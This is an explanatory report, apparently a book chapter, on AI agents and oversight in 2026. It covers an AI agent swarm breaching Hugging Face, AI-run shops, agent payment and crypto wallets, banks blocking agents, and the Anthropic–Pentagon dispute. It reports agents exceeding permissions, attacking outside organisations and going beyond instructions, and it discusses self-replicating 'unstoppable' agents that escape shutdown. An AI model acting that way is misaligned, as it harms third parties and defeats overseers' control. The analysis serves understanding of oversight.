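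The July attack is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate and will sometimes attack an outside organization. It is poor evidence that they can be "persistent", because they lost their access to Hugging Face when the company revoked it, and none is known to have kept running outside OpenAI's control. For Amodei's scenario to come true, agents would have to get better at breaking into systems and at continuing to operate afterward. Defenders would also have to improve more slowly than the agents, which is plausible for hospitals and water companies that can take years to repair their software, as Ortutay notes.

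His window runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. He also wrote that a swarm "could" be capable of this, a claim that will be hard to disprove if nothing happens. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation authority. The US homeland security secretary repeated an acquaintance's theory that superintelligence might be to blame, but said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK attributes three of them to a software bug, a router installation and a shortage of network capacity, and reports no evidence of malicious AI activity.

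### The pauses

OpenAI had paused some of its tests once before the attack, after its agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. The company repaired the fault it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents' behaviour stayed the same. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July fault did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

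The pauses after the attack were more extensive. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI locked away the internal model and stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

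OpenAI also now expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns that don't need a human. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, so its staff now have to justify each grant.

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

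In the earlier example of two competing firms, a firm that holds back alone loses sales to its rival. OpenAI and Anthropic held back anyway, and OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. So firms can hold back despite competition, at least for a few weeks. But the long pauses began only after agents had broken into other organisations, which had to deal with the consequences of tests they had never agreed to. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, although The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about who is liable.

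The technology newsletter Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish as much about the attack as it did. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its own logs in July, and two of the organisations its models had broken into would still not have known about the break-ins. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came at an earlier stage than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had the model.

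## AI agents with money: trading programs, wallets and bank accounts

Computer programs moved money without supervision long before anyone connected a language model to a payment card. Brokers use them to trade shares faster than a person could type the orders. In 2012, a 45-minute fault in one of these programs cost a US broker more than $460 million, and regulators then enforced a rule requiring brokers to put automatic limits on such programs. Language-model agents have since run small shops with real money, and payment companies are competing to let them buy things. But several large US banks are keeping the agents out of customers' accounts.

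### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong there in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's programs, a router called SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The router still contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

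In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. As a result, the same switch started the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

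On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It kept sending orders for each of them because it received no signal that they were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors overpaid and some bought at unusually low prices.

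Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

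Knight had humans on the loop, and one of their interventions made things worse. A hard limit would have worked better. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight took on unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion over 45 minutes), so a working limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

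### A rule for every broker

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required Knight to have such a limit. A news story reposted as *knight capital to pay 12 million fine* (2013) links the rule to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market fell nearly 1,000 points in a few minutes and then rebounded.

The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit before it reaches the market. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker is responsible for these checks even when a customer directs the trading, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

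Knight had been breaking the rule for more than a year. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another of Knight's systems had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere. In 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied.

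Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger lesson for other brokers. But the case also gave them a list of faults to look for, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised firms to consider whether they had any of them.

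A pre-trade limit stops one broker's faulty program. Exchanges also halt trading for everyone when prices move too violently, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

In this case, regulators restricted automated access despite the pressure for speed. The design of the restrictions helps explain why. Pre-trade checks are automatic, so brokers can keep nearly all the speed they want. The rule covers every broker with market access, so none loses business to a less careful rival by obeying it, unlike the firms in the earlier two-firm example. Orders are also easier to check automatically than business decisions, because every order has a price and a quantity that a computer can compare with a limit.

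### An AI shopkeeper

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began studying how a language model runs its own business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the part of the wholesaler.

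Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and gifts. After one customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. After somebody asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value.

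On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not fully understand what caused this.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The newer models probably helped, but so did ordinary office procedures, such as letting the agent see what it had paid for each item and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

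Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, a small real example of the earlier point about reviewers that share a model.

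The agents remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to agree until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee claimed that people were stealing from the fridge, Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent a version to the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

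Even in the second phase, the agent could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before each purchase. It could still lose money by setting prices and granting refunds. A company that wants to limit an agent's access to money therefore has to restrict those powers as well as its use of a payment card.

### A shop with a company card

In 2026 Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

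Luna forgot to schedule anybody for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. It repeatedly ordered too many candles, left price tags off goods and told callers that it had ordered tea, which the shop does not sell, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). By September the shop was losing money fast, and a visitor from the news site SFGATE found no customers there, Slashdot reported. The rent alone is $90,000 a year, so an experienced shopkeeper might have struggled too. Nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison, and the founders never expected this one to make much money.

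In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as many human managers would have done. But according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Surplus candles cost only Andon Labs money, but an agent that manages staff can also harm people who do not own the business. Andon Labs says it limits this risk by employing the staff itself and guaranteeing their pay.

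Other trials have had mixed results. Andon Labs also gave an agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. Business boomed early on, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though the novelty of an AI-run café may have drawn some of the customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and try to earn real profits. Eight of the businesses it lists made 11 sales in total, and each lost between $18 and $503. This suggests that current agents find it harder to earn money than to spend it, though these eight may not be typical.

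### How an agent pays

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number. The agent, or anyone who hijacks it, can then spend up to the card's limit in any shop. Payment companies have developed ways to give agents narrower permission to spend.

A spending mandate is a signed statement of what the user has authorised the agent to buy, such as one train ticket from Lyon to Paris on Friday for no more than 60 euros. The shop and the payment company can check the purchase against it. With a tokenised card, the agent gets a substitute number that works only under certain conditions, and the user can cancel that number without replacing the real card. A crypto wallet holds a cryptographic key, and whoever controls the key can send the money.

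*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the wallet as the point where a model's uncertain output becomes a definite authorisation. The wallet is therefore a good place for hard limits. If a prompt injection makes an agent request a payment to a thief, a wallet that pays only approved recipients will block it. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists such a whitelist among the guardrails in wallets from the company Privy, along with spending limits and time locks, which delay payments.

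The main payment schemes for agents limit purchases in different ways. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025, uses mandates signed by the user. A user who is present signs for the final basket, and one who is away can sign in advance for conditions such as a maximum price. Visa and Mastercard announced tokenised cards for agents the same year, with controls set by the cardholder. OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe built the first version of ChatGPT's checkout around a payment token limited to one shop and a maximum amount, and users confirmed each purchase. A mandate signed in advance or a preset card limit also limits the damage, but it lets the agent buy without asking.

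The fifth scheme, x402, comes from the crypto exchange Coinbase and takes its name from an old web error code, "402 Payment Required". A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet pays, and the site delivers the page or service. The protocol does not limit how much an agent may spend, so protection against overspending depends on the wallet.

All these firms have reasons to move early. Visa and Mastercard want agents' purchases to stay on cards, which earn them fees, while Coinbase wants those purchases to move to crypto. Stripe earns money from processing payments. OpenAI and Google both want shoppers to start with their products. Shops are unlikely to support five competing systems for long, so if a firm waits until agents are more reliable, its rivals may already have set the standard.

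Small payments also create pressure to stop asking users for approval. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that attempts to charge a few cents for a web page have failed repeatedly because people find it tiring to decide whether each page is worth the price. Agents can decide quickly, and users can set a policy instead of approving every payment. If an agent makes 500 payments of two cents each, the total is only $10, but a person who spends ten seconds approving each one will need about 83 minutes. Few people would use a system that required this. A $10 cap makes more sense because it limits the loss without taking up the user's time.

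This market is still small. Allen and colleagues find that crypto is not widely used for payments, and they ask the industry to show that it has advantages for agents, not just that agents can pay with it.

### Wallets with no bank behind them

Allen and colleagues are mostly members of the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group spanning several universities. In their survey, first released in June 2026, they also warn about "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down. Somebody might build one on purpose, or an agent with an ordinary job might escape its limits and copy itself.

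Cutting off an AI system's money is one of the usual ways to stop it. If an agent pays by card, the bank can freeze the account, the card company can decline the payment, and a victim can sometimes get a refund. A crypto network has no such institution. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that no one in any country can disable a wallet at the protocol level. Allen and colleagues add that blockchain payments are final and that an agent's operator may be anonymous. A bad reputation does not help much either, since an agent gets one only after it has done harm.

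Enforcement is also difficult. US financial regulation applies mainly to businesses that exchange crypto for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if an agent holds its own keys and pays other agents directly, with no person directing its payments.

A wallet is only one part of an unstoppable agent, and some of the other parts remain hypothetical.

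| What the agent would need | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| To hold and send money without a bank | Possible with a crypto wallet |
| To buy computing power and use of a model | Some services accept crypto |
| To earn more than it spends | Not reliably shown |
| To copy itself to outside servers | Models can do many of the steps, but not the whole process |
| To survive attempts to shut it down | No known case |

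Allen and colleagues cite two studies of AI models copying themselves. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could create a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could often rent a server or write a program that spreads itself, but could not complete the whole process on outside systems. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Their tests date from 2025, and agents have improved since. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a workspace that someone else was renting, which avoids an identity check.

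Money could remove other obstacles. With a funded wallet, Claude Mythos 5 might have bought the phone number it failed to get in Anthropic's tests.

"Unstoppable" is probably too strong a word for most agents that could exist soon. They would pay mainly in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the dollar, and Allen and colleagues note that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can and do freeze tokens when sanctions require it. An agent also needs a model to run on, and if it rents one from Anthropic or OpenAI, the company can cut it off. Only an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on servers whose owners ignore complaints would escape both controls, and it would still have to pay its bills. Judging by the shops, it might go bankrupt before anyone managed to shut it down, although an agent run by a thief would not need an honest income.

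Allen and colleagues suggest building spending caps and circuit breakers into the payment infrastructure. A circuit breaker would suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly accelerates, much as an exchange halts a volatile market. Knight lacked similar safeguards. They would help an owner whose agent goes wrong, but someone who wants an unstoppable agent would look for a service without them. The market access rule works because a program must go through a broker to reach the exchange, but some people find crypto wallets useful because they can use them without one.

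### The banks shut agents out

Banks and brokerages control access to the accounts they hold, and in October 2026 several said they were blocking outside AI agents. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (quoted in Cybernews, *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*). The bank confirmed it already blocked agents that log in with a customer's password. The next day Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was doing the same (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*).

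On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected agents inside customers' accounts and that some of the agents seemed to go beyond their instructions. A few had contacted bank call centres. Two people familiar with the situation confirmed to Reuters that the banks were restricting agents' access, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. In many cases customers had given the agents their passwords, so only the banks considered the access unauthorised.

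Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents from its platforms, although it had not seen any rogue ones there. Bank of America is restricting access while it works out who is liable for an agent's payments, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Citi bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets approved services read some data. Schwab plans a connection through which agents can look up balances and do research but not move money. This is the same distinction between reading and paying as in the train ticket example, except that the bank decides which permissions to grant, not the user.

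No report so far confirms that a customer lost money. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Wurster put the number of attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, which is very few for a firm with $13.3 trillion of clients' assets. But a hijacked agent with a customer's password could empty the account. A stolen or borrowed password provides no clear limits on the agent, no way to stop it and no record of what it did. T.J. Marlin, who heads Guardrail Technologies, told Scripps News that an AI that handles people's money needs all three.

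### Caution or self-protection

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts in the US pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo that Pan reports. Banks rely on these low-interest deposits to fund loans. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Sløk, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which software moves customers' savings to whichever account pays most.

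Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the idea "completely overdone", because customers have long been able to move their money online quickly. But most have not, which is why the cheap deposits still exist. An agent that compares rates every night would not depend on customers remembering or getting around to it, so Sløk's worry is reasonable, even if nobody knows how many people would use one.

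Bank shares came under pressure in September after Muse, an agent from Meta, topped the app download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). JPMorgan has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, its own tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to get a better return, but it does not allow outside agents to do the same job. It had earlier moved to charge companies that collect customers' account data on behalf of other apps. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are rewriting their customer agreements to set out who is liable and to prohibit unauthorised automated access.

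This does not prove that the security concerns are a pretext. JPMorgan can test, limit and switch off its own tool, but it cannot do so with Meta's. The banks also still let approved services read balances, which is enough for an agent to tell a customer about a better rate. A bank that cared only about its deposits would want to stop this too. Most likely, security and the wish to keep deposits both give banks reasons for the restrictions, which makes them easy to adopt.

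It also makes them more durable than most promises of restraint. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm gained sales by widening access. But a large bank with plenty of low-interest deposits may lose money by widening access, so it has a reason to restrict agents even without an agreement with its rivals. A small online bank that pays 4% would gain deposits if agents could move money freely. It could give agents access, but the money would still have to leave an account at a bank that blocks them.

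Bank of America's proposal offers a way to tell whether a bank is refusing agents for security or to protect its deposits. Once a bank can identify agents reliably and have customers approve each payment, it could let an agent prepare a transfer to a competitor's savings account for the customer to confirm. A bank that still refused would have a weak security argument and would mainly be protecting its deposits.

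## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over weapons

Banks can keep agents out of the accounts they control, but a company that sells an AI model to an army has less control because the army runs the model on its own systems and connects it to whatever it likes. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and in March 2026 the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. One court has ruled against the exclusion, and another has upheld it under a different law.

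### What Anthropic allowed and refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread the company's AI through the department.

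Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They also permitted weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). From the start, however, they prohibited two uses, which the company called mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

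The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes what the second of these could look like. Claude would identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike. On that description, an officer could still have Claude rank targets and then choose one personally. The surveillance limit protected only Americans.

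Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its military terms and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The company might never have known if an officer had broken the terms.

### Reliability and rights

Dario Amodei argued to the Pentagon that Anthropic's model, Claude, was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. In an email of 15 January 2026 he wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. A more reliable model could weaken Amodei's argument. The Pentagon could also answer it with results from the tests it already runs on each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

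Anthropic's main objection to domestic surveillance was that it violates fundamental rights, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That objection would apply even if the model were perfectly reliable. The company also held that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold millions of records about ordinary people but have staff to read only a few. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. Anthropic was also concerned about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

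The complaint that Anthropic was making public policy is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is good enough for a task, but it has no special standing to judge whether the law on surveillance is strict enough. Amodei made the two limits harder to separate in his January essay, where he discussed both surveillance and weapons as dangers to democracy and called for "bright red lines".

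### The "any lawful use" term

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, made this demand a general rule by instructing his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In the same memo he accepted the logic of a race unusually openly for an official document. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the line: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

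Under this term, the law sets the only limits on use, and the main rules on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. The department did say it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing over who would decide in future rather than over a particular weapon.

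Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and excluding its products from defence systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

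Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He completed the paperwork on 3 March, under two laws.

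Negotiations continued in the meantime. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

### The Pentagon's case

Commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. If a missile defence system relies on a model that might refuse a task, the crew may discover the refusal when a missile is already on its way. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, thought it reasonable to fear that a critical system running on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He pointed out that Claude had already refused requests from government users. These involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages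 describing violence (PJ Media, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*, 2026).

The Pentagon also argued that a supplier should not be part of the chain of command. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in battle can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon and "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Michael welcomed the September ruling in a post quoted by MeriTalk, saying soldiers could rest easier because companies would not "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

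This second argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Amodei. People who like his two limits might object if another supplier refused to let its software help defend an ally. Congress could write both limits into law, and "any lawful use" would then exclude the uses they prohibit.

The evidence for an operational danger is weaker. The best documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found that one unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation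 with a software vendor, and that the company did nothing to stop it. Michael's own memo called the use "clearly permitted", and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to it.

Michael had also warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government later gave up this claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model after handing it over. That left the risk that a future version might arrive with unwelcome behaviour trained into it. This risk is real, since testers can't try every situation, but Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

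An "any lawful use" term does not remove that risk either. It can stop a supplier from suing or complaining, but it doesn't affect what the model does when an officer gives it an unfamiliar order. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic kept Claude away from targeting for much the same reason. People who can't predict when a model will refuse to fire also can't be sure when it will fire at the wrong people.

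The argument about authority is therefore the stronger half of the Pentagon's case, and it is a good reason to switch to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. The designation is harder to justify. In court the government said that ending its own contract would leave Claude in products it bought from other companies. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

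### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to go to two courts because the newer law sends disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but a few differences turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
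| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas, Rao, Henderson) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin had already provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth's staff had also skipped legally required steps. For example, they sent Congress no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had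 no legal basis for barring contractors from all commercial activity with the company. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military supply during a war. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

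Katsas's ruling in September depended largely on the word "manipulate", which he read neutrally to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that intentions are irrelevant under section 4713. Section 3252 refers to adversaries who subvert a system, which suggests bad intent, so he saw no conflict with Lin's reading of that law.

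He closed by weighing the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation against the danger that an unconstrained one might invent targets. He wrote that the president and Hegseth had to balance these dangers and had not exceeded their powers. He did not rule that Claude is fit to choose targets or that the Pentagon's policy is wise.

The difference between the laws explains why the two designations had different outcomes, but not why the courts disagreed about Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She pointed to Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to the timing, one day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic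 rejected a contract term. He reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public campaigning for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his essays.

The courts disagreed partly because Lin's case included Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts and the government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion. But Hegseth ordered the exclusion in one of those posts, so it is hard to see how both courts can be right about his motive.

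### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, would have ruled for Anthropic. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats like foreign sabotage, and that Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. PJ Media, quoting Bloomberg Law, mistakenly credits her with the majority opinion, which Katsas wrote.

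The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier might do without malice, so the wording alone doesn't settle the matter. Her point about consequences is harder to answer. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces a restriction the Pentagon dislikes must give in or risk being called a national security threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could "deny" the government the use of its product, which is one of the harms in the statute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics firm that keeps its staff out of a war zone would also count. A definition that covers nearly every supplier does little to help the government find the dangerous ones,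 and it gives the government great power over the rest.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's requirement to give the company notice and hear from it first. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's (2026) *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

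On 18 November, the government filed its opposition to Anthropic's request for a rehearing. It argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Contractors may disagree, because they now have to search their software for Claude.

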